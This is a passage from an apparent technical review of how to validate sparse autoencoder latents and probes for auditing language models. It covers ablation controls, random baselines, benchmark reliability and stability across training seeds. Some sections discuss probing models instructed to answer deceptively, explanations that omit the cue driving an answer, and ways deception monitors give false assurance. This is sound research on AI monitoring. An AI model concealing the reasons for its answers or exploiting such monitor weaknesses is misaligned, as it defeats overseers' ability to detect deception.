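Bal also applied the three measures to a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Bal had no true directions to compare against, so he or she estimated one for each of 83 concepts by writing eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, then taking the difference between the two sets' average activation vectors at the last token. Bal lowered the threshold for a match to a cosine of 0.5. Seven concepts met it, but for one of them the matching latent never fired.

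One of the seven matched latents was silent, a rate of 14% with a 95% interval from below 1% to 58%. That latent had only eight chances to fire, and a latent with a sensitivity of 31% would miss all eight about 5% of the time. It might also have fired on earlier tokens. The seven matches are themselves loose, because an atom with a cosine of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the concept direction's squared length. Their median ablation specificity was 1.63, with an interval from 0.05 to 5.34, which is consistent with no selective effect.

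A few atoms were the nearest match for many concepts. One was nearest to eight, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with absolute cosines between 0.30 and 0.70. Bal suggests that the dictionary may have too few separate directions for these concepts. The overlap could also come from something the prompts have in common, and more concepts shared an atom when Bal built prompts from a shared template. The check shows that an auditor can run these measures on a real dictionary, but it gives no usable estimate of how often matched latents are silent.

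### What a probe detects and what changes the answer

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse in larger models. Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the activation vector, and causally used if changing it changes the model's behavior.

One study gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively. A direction in the layer 20 activation vectors separated true from false statements almost perfectly. The study then ranked the latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary in two ways, by how well their atoms aligned with this direction and by how much a small change in each latent would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 latents in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

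Next, they ablated sets of 16 latents and counted how often the answer changed:

| Latents ablated | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest by sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The most aligned latents shifted the probe's reading three times as much as the shared latents but changed half as many answers, so alignment alone is a poor guide to influence. What the probe measured was still relevant to the answer. The set of latents that shifted its reading most also changed the most answers, and removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers.

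In a test on 800 statements, ablating the shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the changed answers aren't evidence that ablation made the model honest. The latents influenced which word the model gave, and an auditor who counted only the changed answers could mistake that for control over deception.

Random latents are also a weak comparison. Most of a dictionary's 16,384 latents are inactive on any one input, so ablating a random 16 removes almost nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used a better control, sets of latents matched to the chosen ones on how often and how strongly they fired. Ablating the nine chosen latents cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating a matched set of nine instead left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over twenty such sets.

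### Matched null directions

Directions need comparable controls too. An auditor can apply the same intervention to a null direction, which shouldn't carry the concept, to measure how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering with a single random direction changed the measured outcome by about 7 percentage points. The concept direction had a much larger effect, but comparing it only with no steering would have misstated the size of that effect.

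Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used a stricter null to test whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned it.

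In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh could predict about 95% of the variation that the choice of cue produced in the activation vectors. Erasing the corresponding direction had a measurable effect on the first word of the explanation, about 0.28% as large as the effect of changing the cue. This was more than the effect of erasing random directions that matched the overall spread of the activation vectors. But erasing directions fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Eftekharizadeh had set the limit at 50% in advance, and so did not count the effect as specific to the cue.

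The scrambled control may be too strict. It uses the same measured differences between prompts as the real fit, with only the labels shuffled. Since the cue explains nearly all the variation in those differences, the scrambled directions probably still lie mostly in the part of the space that represents cues. Their large effect is good evidence that the intervention wasn't specific to one pair of options, but much weaker evidence that the explanation ignores the cue. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the tests did not establish causal use.

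A null also has to change the activation vector by about as much as the real edit does. Erasing a direction removes the vector's component along it, so erasing two directions of equal length can change the vector by very different amounts. In the 3B model, the real and scrambled edits were similar in size. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test when Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue component instead of erasing it. But the real edits in that model were roughly three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the random ones, which could explain the pass.

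Some concept directions clearly beat their controls. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested directions computed from contrasting examples of a behaviour at 109 settings. These directions raised the behaviour score by 0.124 on average, while null directions matched for size, fitted to shuffled labels, or matched for their effect on unrelated prompts all stayed near zero. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), by contrast, a group of learned atoms raised bids in a card game by 0.03 to 0.06, while the best random directions raised them by 0.05 to 0.10. Without the random directions for comparison, the atoms' effect would have looked like evidence for a meaningful feature.

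### Which audit claims need an intervention

An auditor who uses a latent only to find texts that contain a concept doesn't need causal evidence. The latent can be a good detector even if the model never uses it. Claims about what influenced the model's behaviour are different:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Intervention needed? |
|---|---|---|
| This text contains the concept | Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate | No |
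| This text does not contain the concept | Sensitivity on similar texts, specificity and the base rate | No |
| The activation vector carries information about the concept | A probe that works on new examples and separates correlated concepts | No |
| This latent influenced the answer | Ablation on inputs where it fires, compared with equally active latents | Yes |
| Adding this atom changes behaviour | Steering with the correct sign, compared with matched null directions | Yes |
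| The model does not use the concept | Interventions on every known representation of it, using a method that can detect a real effect | Yes |

Bal also recommends ablation for validating a monitor, but ablation can't replace the first two kinds of evidence. Ablating a latent on inputs that contain the concept doesn't show how often the latent fires on inputs without it. A certificate for the whole dictionary doesn't show this either. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) prove bounds on how well a model's predictions survive when an SAE reconstruction replaces its activation vectors, but explicitly exclude the meaning and causal role of individual latents.

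Successful steering is also weak evidence that a feature's label is correct. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that even random directions can steer effectively if the strength adapts to the context, although they don't reliably detect concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries of random directions also do well on a causal editing test.

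The last claim in the table is the hardest to support, because an ablation or steering test can show no effect for many reasons. The latent may have been silent, another latent may carry the same information, or the intervention may not work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) checked whether its intervention worked by first steering at the position where the model gives its answer, where the researchers expected an effect. The answer changed in none of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion from the steering experiment. An auditor who skips such a check could report a broken test as evidence that a model doesn't use a concept.

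## Dictionaries with random directions as a baseline

A matched null direction tests a single intervention. Researchers can test a whole dictionary in a similar way by fixing part of it at random values, training the rest and running the usual evaluations. If this partly random SAE scores about as well as an ordinary one, a good score is weak evidence that the ordinary SAE found the model's own features. The main study of this kind, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, starts with synthetic data, where the true features are known.

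### Good reconstruction with few true features

The synthetic data have 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active on each input. The researchers trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared on about 1 input in 16 and the rarest on 1 in 300,000. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

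Nearly all the recovered features were common, which explains how reconstruction can be good when recovery is poor. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE that recovered exactly the top 8% would miss every feature that appears on fewer than 1 input in 35. For TopK, at 43%, the cutoff would be about 1 in 1,100. Many of the concepts auditors care about are probably rarer than that.

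Korznikov and colleagues argue that real networks would be even harder, because their features are correlated. But the data they used also have unusually many features for the number of dimensions, and language models have far more dimensions. Even if all active features had strength 1 and the encoder rows matched the true directions perfectly, interference would give the 3,180 absent features scores of around 0.45 above or below zero. By a rough calculation, about 13 of the 20 highest scores would then belong to absent features.

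The training settings may also be partly responsible. On SynthSAEBench, the larger synthetic test described earlier, Korznikov and colleagues again found that TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka SAEs worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose benchmark it is, found that Matryoshka SAEs did best of the five designs they tested, which did not include TopK. The two papers measure recovery slightly differently, but that alone seems unlikely to reverse the order of Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU.

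### Three ways to freeze a dictionary

For the tests on real activations, the researchers trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- Frozen decoder: the atoms keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- Softly frozen decoder: the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
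- Frozen encoder: the encoder rows stay random, and only the firing thresholds and the atoms learn.

The abstract reports that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Interpretability here is the detection score of a latent's description. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single most relevant latent classifies texts by concept.

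No single baseline achieved all three scores. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the softly frozen one. These are the averages over three training runs for BatchTopK:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Softly frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
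| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 on causal editing, because the score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving everything else alone. For example, the test might change the latents for "Paris" so that the model's answer for the city's country becomes Japan but its answer for the language stays French. The frozen decoder's 0.554 is therefore barely better than no edit, while the trained SAE's 0.720 is a clear improvement. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing. The trained SAE scored only 0.527 there, so the test barely distinguishes a good dictionary from a broken one on that model.

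### Weak metrics or weak features?

These results may mean that the metrics are too weak to detect what training adds, or that the learned directions don't add much. Korznikov and colleagues favour the first reading and call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

The detailed results mostly support that. The trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, which covered two SAE designs and three model layers. They were significantly better at single-latent probing in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20. With only three runs per comparison, the lack of a significant difference in the rest is weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good, so "match" overstates the result.

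The softly frozen decoder is the best evidence for the second reading, because it equalled the trained SAE at editing. But its atoms only have to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, which leaves a lot of room to learn. An atom at that limit is 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction set by training. It could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, whereas a random atom in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02. The paper calculates that an atom has essentially no chance of starting at a cosine of 0.8 or more with a given feature, which rules out a close match but not a partial one.

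Tightening the limit to 0.95 caps the learned part at 0.31 of the atom's length, and the editing score fell only to 0.681. The score was 0.562 for a decoder frozen at the same kind of random start. A small learned component therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between a frozen decoder and a trained one. Learned directions seem to matter for editing, although the atoms needn't look much like true features to score well.

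The frozen decoder is also a limited baseline for detection, because its encoder is fully trained. Probing and interpretability both depend on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. The frozen encoder is the better comparison for an auditor who wants a detector. It did worse than the trained SAE at probing, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

Some trained dictionaries easily beat random ones. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) studied a transformer trained on disease histories and measured how well simple rules could predict each feature's activity. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the median was 0.699 for SAE latents and 0.220 for random features. Thresholding the model's own coordinates scored higher than both, at 0.751, so beating random directions shows that the SAE learned something but not that an SAE was needed to find it.

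### Good labels from random language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the model instead of the dictionary. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then had a language model label a sample of latents from each SAE and tested the labels by fuzzing.

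For the largest model, scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model. The gap was wider for small models. In another control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the labels then scored near chance.

One explanation, suggested by that control, is that a random network still tends to produce similar activation vectors whenever it processes the same word. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "nature", and the label "the word nature" will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about nature. Defenders of SAEs replied that labelling pipelines favour such single-token latents because their labels are the easiest to write and check.

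Measurements by Heap and colleagues support this reply. They calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of zero, and one that divides its activation evenly among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract, but stayed low in random models. So trained models seem to yield different latents, but the labelling score doesn't reflect the difference.

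A latent labelled "deception" could get a high score by firing only on "lie" and "lied", and an SAE trained on a random model could also have such a latent. To rule this out, an auditor needs to test the latent on deceptive texts without those words and honest texts with them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a formal test. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent brain activity in a dead fish.) The auditor applies the same method to $B$ randomised models and counts the number $m$ that score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

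$$p=\frac{1+m}{1+B}$$

If none of 19 randomised models scores as well, $p$ is 0.05. A low p-value makes it unlikely that random computation produced the score, but the label could still be wrong.

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. For single-latent probing, two individual runs had to differ by at least 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The headline gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is only 0.03, although averaging over three runs somewhat lowers the difference required. A newer probing test, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, can detect a difference of 0.004.

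The threshold for labelling scores was 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 may well be real. The comparison is rough, though, because the two papers sampled latents differently.

Chanin also checked whether scores improve as an SAE trains. On two tests, they often got worse. One was the spurious-concept check described earlier, which ablates latents to remove a confusion between two properties. The other, targeted probe perturbation, ablates the latents for one class and checks whether only that class's probe loses accuracy. When these tests ablated 500 latents, nearly untrained SAEs scored higher than fully trained ones.

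Neither of those checks shows whether a benchmark measures the right thing, so Chanin used SynthSAEBench to compare benchmark scores with how well SAEs recovered known features. He trained 35 SAEs on its data and built a perfect one, with the correct direction and activations for each of the first 4,096 features. The spurious-concept check ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones at its standard setting. With 500 latents ablated, its scores correlated at −0.64 with how well the atoms matched the true directions. For targeted probe perturbation at its standard setting, the correlation was about zero. He recommends that researchers stop using both benchmarks.

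Single-latent probing did much better, with a correlation of 0.70 when the concept was a single feature that the SAE had room to learn. But probing with 16 latents can give a mediocre dictionary a near-perfect score. Almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features it had room to learn, while the SAEs' average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The synthetic test can't cover labelling or causal editing, because labelling requires real text and editing requires a real language model. These are two of the three measures in the main comparison with frozen baselines, and we still don't know how closely they track the recovery of true features.

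### The best of 65,536 latents

Dictionary-wide scores are averages, but an auditor usually cares about one latent. The auditor typically finds it by comparing thousands of latents on labelled examples and keeping the one that scores best, which is another way a meaningless latent can end up with a high score.

Suppose a dictionary has 65,536 latents, none of which has anything to do with the concept. If their scores vary independently and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest will on average be about 4.3 standard errors above zero. A simple upper bound on that average is

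$$\sqrt{2\ln 65{,}536}\approx4.7$$

Noise alone would give a latent chosen in advance a score of at least 4.3 standard errors with a probability of about 1 in 120,000, but with 65,536 latents to choose from, we should expect the best one to score about that high by chance.

A common score for a latent is the AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher reading on a random text with the concept than on a random text without it. With 50 texts of each kind, an uninformative latent has an expected AUROC of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.058, so the best of 65,536 such latents would score about 0.75 by chance. The figure is lower for real dictionaries, because many latents are inactive on most texts and some rise and fall together. But the maximum depends only weakly on the number of latents. With 1,024, it would still be about 0.69, or 3.2 standard errors above 0.5.

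*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that most apparent discoveries among 32,000 latents may be false if researchers don't correct for the number of tests. It adapts a statistical method called knockoffs, which creates fake copies of the latents that have similar correlations with one another but no extra information about the concept. The number of fakes that pass selection estimates how many real latents passed by chance.

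A simpler remedy is to select a latent on one set of texts and test it on another, where any advantage it had by chance should disappear. If 20 latents reach the second test and all are useless, about one will still pass at the 5% level, so the auditor should lower the level to 0.25%.

The second set also has to contain enough examples. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selected latents on one part of its data and tested them on another. The twelve latents that first looked most selective responded to tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text. The study then required at least 60 occurrences to score a concept.

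A latent can also align with a concept by chance. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to a given concept's direction will have a cosine of about 0.09 with it. This alignment persists on fresh data, so the latent will still carry a little information about the concept there. To measure how much chance alignment contributes, the auditor has to search a random dictionary of the same size in the same way, and that dictionary should be equally sparse. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which used trained and random dictionaries to predict properties of clinical trials, kept the 24 largest activations per token in each. Otherwise about half of the random directions would have been active on each token.

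### A neutrino model with measured labels

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) give an example of a careful search. Their model reconstructs the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light recorded by IceCube, a detector buried in Antarctic ice. They trained a dictionary of 1,024 latents on the model's 256-dimensional summary of each event.

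The setting has a big advantage over a deception audit because the detector data determine the labels, so nobody has to judge them. For example, the researchers call an event clean if less than 5% of its light pulses and less than 5% of its total charge are flagged for incomplete digitisation.

The researchers divided a million simulated events into separate sets for training the dictionary, checking its reconstruction, finding candidate latents, validating them and testing their causal effects. To qualify as a main candidate, a latent needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the discovery set. It also had to keep distinguishing events with the property from events without it after the two groups were matched on pulse count, total charge, the number of unflagged pulses and the neutrino's direction. The researchers fixed these rules before the final evaluation.

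Many latents looked promising at first. As the share of flagged pulses rose, the average activity of 194 latents fell steadily and that of another 135 rose. Only two passed as main candidates, one for clean events and one for events dominated by flagged pulses. A weaker latent for clean events also remained after the matching.

| Latent | Clean events in its top 1%, relative to average | AUROC | Lowest AUROC after matching | Outcome |
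|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 15.4 times | 0.913 | 0.818 | Accepted |
| 946 | 15.2 times | 0.601 | 0.510 | Rejected |

These discovery-set results show why top examples are not enough. Clean events were about equally concentrated among the strongest activations of both latents, so a labelling pipeline that used only those examples would probably have called both "clean events". But latent 946 was a poor classifier overall and performed at chance when the events were matched to be otherwise similar. Latent 640 scored 0.911 on new events and still scored 0.79 after matching.

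The researchers then narrowed the label from "clean" to "bright-clean" because latent 640 also distinguished bright clean events from dim clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.82. An auditor could narrow a "deception" label in the same way, by looking for differences among the deceptive texts.

A validated latent does not necessarily affect every output. Ablating latent 640 (setting it to zero) changed the error in the model's predicted direction by only 0.03 degrees, about as much as ablating unrelated latents that fired equally often. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second output module to estimate the size of that error from the same activation vectors. Ablating latent 640 raised this estimate by roughly a third, far more than ablating the unrelated latents did.

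No latent in this dictionary passed the tests for an event's depth in the detector, but a dictionary trained on an earlier layer had a depth latent with an AUROC of 0.986. A linear probe on the final layer also predicted aspects of an event's shape that no single latent captured. An auditor who finds no validated latent for deception should therefore try other layers and a probe before concluding that the model doesn't represent deception.

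## Whether separately trained dictionaries find the same features

Random baselines test a dictionary as a whole. To test whether a single latent is an accident of training, a researcher can train a second dictionary from different random starting weights (a different seed) and look for the latent there. If the latent exists only because of the first run's starting weights, it will probably be missing from the second dictionary.

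Agreement between runs isn't enough to show that a feature belongs to the model, because separate runs can produce the same error. In the earlier hedging example, every well-trained run would learn the same tilted atom.

Agreement between runs isn't necessary for recovering the true features either. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 160 atoms on synthetic data with 80 true features. The atoms matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but the average between atoms from different runs was only 0.77. Because there are more atoms than true features, several atoms can represent one feature about equally well, and different runs learn different ones. Part of the gap also arises because the first average covers only the 80 best-matched atoms, while the second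 covers all 160.

### Matching atoms and the random null

Latents have no fixed order, so a comparison starts by pairing them up. If the two dictionaries have atoms $a_i$ and $b_j$ of length 1, a method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that maximises the total cosine similarity:

$$\sum_i a_i\cdot b_{\pi(i)}$$

A simpler rule matches each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if two atoms share the same neighbour. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two rules matched nearly the same features in GPT-2.

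Most studies count two atoms as the same feature if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. This threshold is lenient because an atom halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each. A clean "deception" atom in one run could therefore match an equal blend of deception and money in another.

How much a high cosine shows also depends on what random dictionaries would score. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one nearest to a given atom has a cosine of about 0.14, so chance can't explain a match at 0.7. With far fewer dimensions, chance can produce matches that high. In another of Song and colleagues' experiments, with 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features and ordinary L1 SAEs 0.63. By a rough calculation, random dictionaries of that size would score about 0.6, so the L1 SAEs may have recovered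 almost nothing.

The null dictionary must have the same number of atoms as the real one. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that even untrained SAEs match human-labelled concepts better as they get larger, because more latents produce more chance matches. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, compares its matched cosines with those between two random dictionaries of the same size.

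Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used a stricter null. They randomly rotated one of the two dictionaries, which preserves the angles among its atoms, including any clusters, but destroys its correspondence with the other dictionary. For Pythia-70M, no rotated pair reached 0.7. They also compared the latents' activations, which had a median correlation of 0.90 for the real matched pairs, compared with at most 0.03 for an atom's second-best match.

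None of these nulls shows that the agreement comes from what the model has learned. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features recurred across seeds, but the features' labels could still score well, as they did in the tests by Heap and colleagues.

### How much depends on the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. They called a latent shared if matching by encoder rows and matching by atoms both paired it with the same latent in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with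 nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a detection score of 0.865, but its similarity to its assigned partner in the other run was 0.10. An auditor could therefore find a convincing latent in one run that has no close match in another.

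Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and counted how often each latent from one run reappeared in the other 95. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. Removing the unstable latents hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also fired less often, and their labels more often described word fragments.

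These latents rarely recurred individually, but the subspace they spanned did, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in synthetic data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a plane. Separate runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can cover a plane about equally well. A latent that fails to recur may therefore be one run's version of something the model does represent.

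Dictionaries can perform similarly and still share few features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million activation vectors. On Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million vectors was enough to come close to the reference on reconstruction and several benchmarks. But by Paulo and Belrose's definition, the BatchTopK dictionary trained on 5 million vectors shared only 2.2% of its latents with the reference. With 50 million vectors, the figure was 28.9%.

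Even these figures may overstate the agreement between separately trained dictionaries. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index number in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that in short training runs with different seeds, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between atoms was within 1.5% of the random null.

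The seed can also change a causal result. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, studied AION-1, a model trained on sky images and catalogue data. One input is a mask that marks where the survey's software detected an object. Moving the mask off a galaxy makes the model's brightness estimate collapse, although the image hasn't changed. Kendiukhov trained 15 dictionaries and, for each one, built a steering direction from the latents that responded most to a correct mask, then measured how much of the lost brightness the steering restored.

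The results ranged from 26.0% to 74.7%. Three dictionaries that differed only in their seed restored 62.8%, 63.9% and 45.5%, a spread of 18.4 percentage points. A baseline that requires no dictionary, the difference between average activation vectors with correct and displaced masks, restored 64.3%. A researcher who trained only one dictionary might therefore conclude that dictionaries nearly match this baseline or do much worse, depending on the seed. Reconstruction error did not predict which dictionaries would steer well.

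Each run had different latents and a new selection from them, so the experiment doesn't separate variation in the latents from variation in the selection. An auditor who searches a dictionary for a deception latent faces both.

### A theory of atomic features

One response to these results is that a model has no single set of features to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that it does have one, and that each dictionary recovers the more common part of it. Their postulate is that a model has $M$ true features, whose directions are the columns of a matrix $A$, and that the activation vector for every input $x$ is exactly

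$$f(x)=A\,z(x)$$

The strengths in $z(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are nonzero. The directions must also have what mathematicians call the lower restricted isometry property. For some fixed $\gamma>0$ and every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries,

$$\lVert Av\rVert_2\ge\gamma\lVert v\rVert_2$$

This condition means that no combination of up to $2K$ feature directions comes close to cancelling out. Like the spark condition described earlier, it makes the sparse code unique for a fixed dictionary.

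The uniqueness theorem extends this to the dictionary itself, provided that the inputs include every combination of $K$ features at sufficiently varied strengths. Suppose another dictionary with the same property also reproduces every vector exactly. It must be identical to the first, apart from the order of its atoms, if any of these holds:

- It has $M$ atoms and uses up to $K$ at a time.
- It uses fewer than $K$ at a time, whatever its size.
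- It has fewer than $M$ atoms and uses fewer than $2K$ at a time.

So a dictionary with even one atom fewer than $M$ needs at least twice as many active atoms on some inputs. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary that merges "tree" and "sidewalk" into one word. Describing a tree alone then takes two words, the merged one and another that removes the sidewalk. The theorem doesn't rule out dictionaries with more than $M$ atoms, and Song and colleagues found that runs with these larger dictionaries disagreed despite good recovery.

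Real dictionaries probably have far fewer than $M$ atoms and reconstruct only approximately. The recovery principle covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, with the features sorted from most to least common. For a dictionary of $m$ atoms, the tail mass is

$$T(m)=\sum_{j=m+1}^{M}p_j$$

A dictionary with the right sparsity and a nearly optimal loss recovers every feature for which $p_i\ge C\,T(m)$, where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As the dictionary grows, the tail mass $T(m)$ shrinks, so rarer features meet this threshold. The proof assumes that every feature sometimes occurs without each of the others. A separate version of the result covers parent and child features, such as "starts with S" and "short". It guarantees latents that fire at the right times, but their atoms may differ from the true directions.

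The guarantee is weak in practice. If $p_i$ falls in proportion to $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, the number of guaranteed features grows only as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. If $\alpha=2$ and we ignore the constant, a dictionary of 131,072 atoms is guaranteed to recover only about the 362 most common features. Peng and colleagues found much better recovery in simulations and think a stronger theorem is possible.

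### Testing the theory on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Nemotron and one from Google's Gemini family. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, for uses such as search. The researchers trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts.

The theory predicts that features in a small dictionary will persist in larger ones. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of atoms for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Matching latents by their activations instead gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

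Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share features that are common in both. Across pairs of training sets, including one with Wikipedia-based data and one without, 26% to 59% of atoms matched. The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions that explain the most variance. At most 15% of its directions matched, with a median of 1%. PCA is a weak baseline because a small change in the data can rotate two directions that explain similar amounts of variance. Its low match rate shows that similar data don't automatically produce matching directions, but the same test could also support other theories of sparse features.

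The most surprising prediction is that general features that disappear as a dictionary grows should return as it grows further. This happened in the Gemini dictionaries for words starting with "a". The table gives the share of words on which the best latent for "a" fired.

| Latents in dictionary | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
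| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The largest dictionaries also allowed 128 active latents per text, while the small ones allowed 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the small dictionaries' limit to 128, the dip disappeared. The parent latent was therefore missing mainly because too few latents could be active, and dictionary width may have had little to do with the latent's return.

### Why the studies disagree

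Some of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as a match:

| Study | Dictionary | What had to match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | Encoder row and atom, in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Atom, in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 latents | Atom, in both of two other runs | 64% |
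| Peng and colleagues | Embedding models, 4,096 latents | Atom, in all five larger dictionaries | 69% to 73% |

The lowest share of matches comes from the largest dictionary in the only study in the table that also required the encoder rows to agree. Wider dictionaries generally agree less. The recovery principle can explain this because the extra latents go to rarer features, so the share of matches can fall even while the number of matches rises. In a Pythia-160M dictionary, Song and colleagues found an average matched cosine of 0.514 for the rarest latents and 0.964 for the most frequent.

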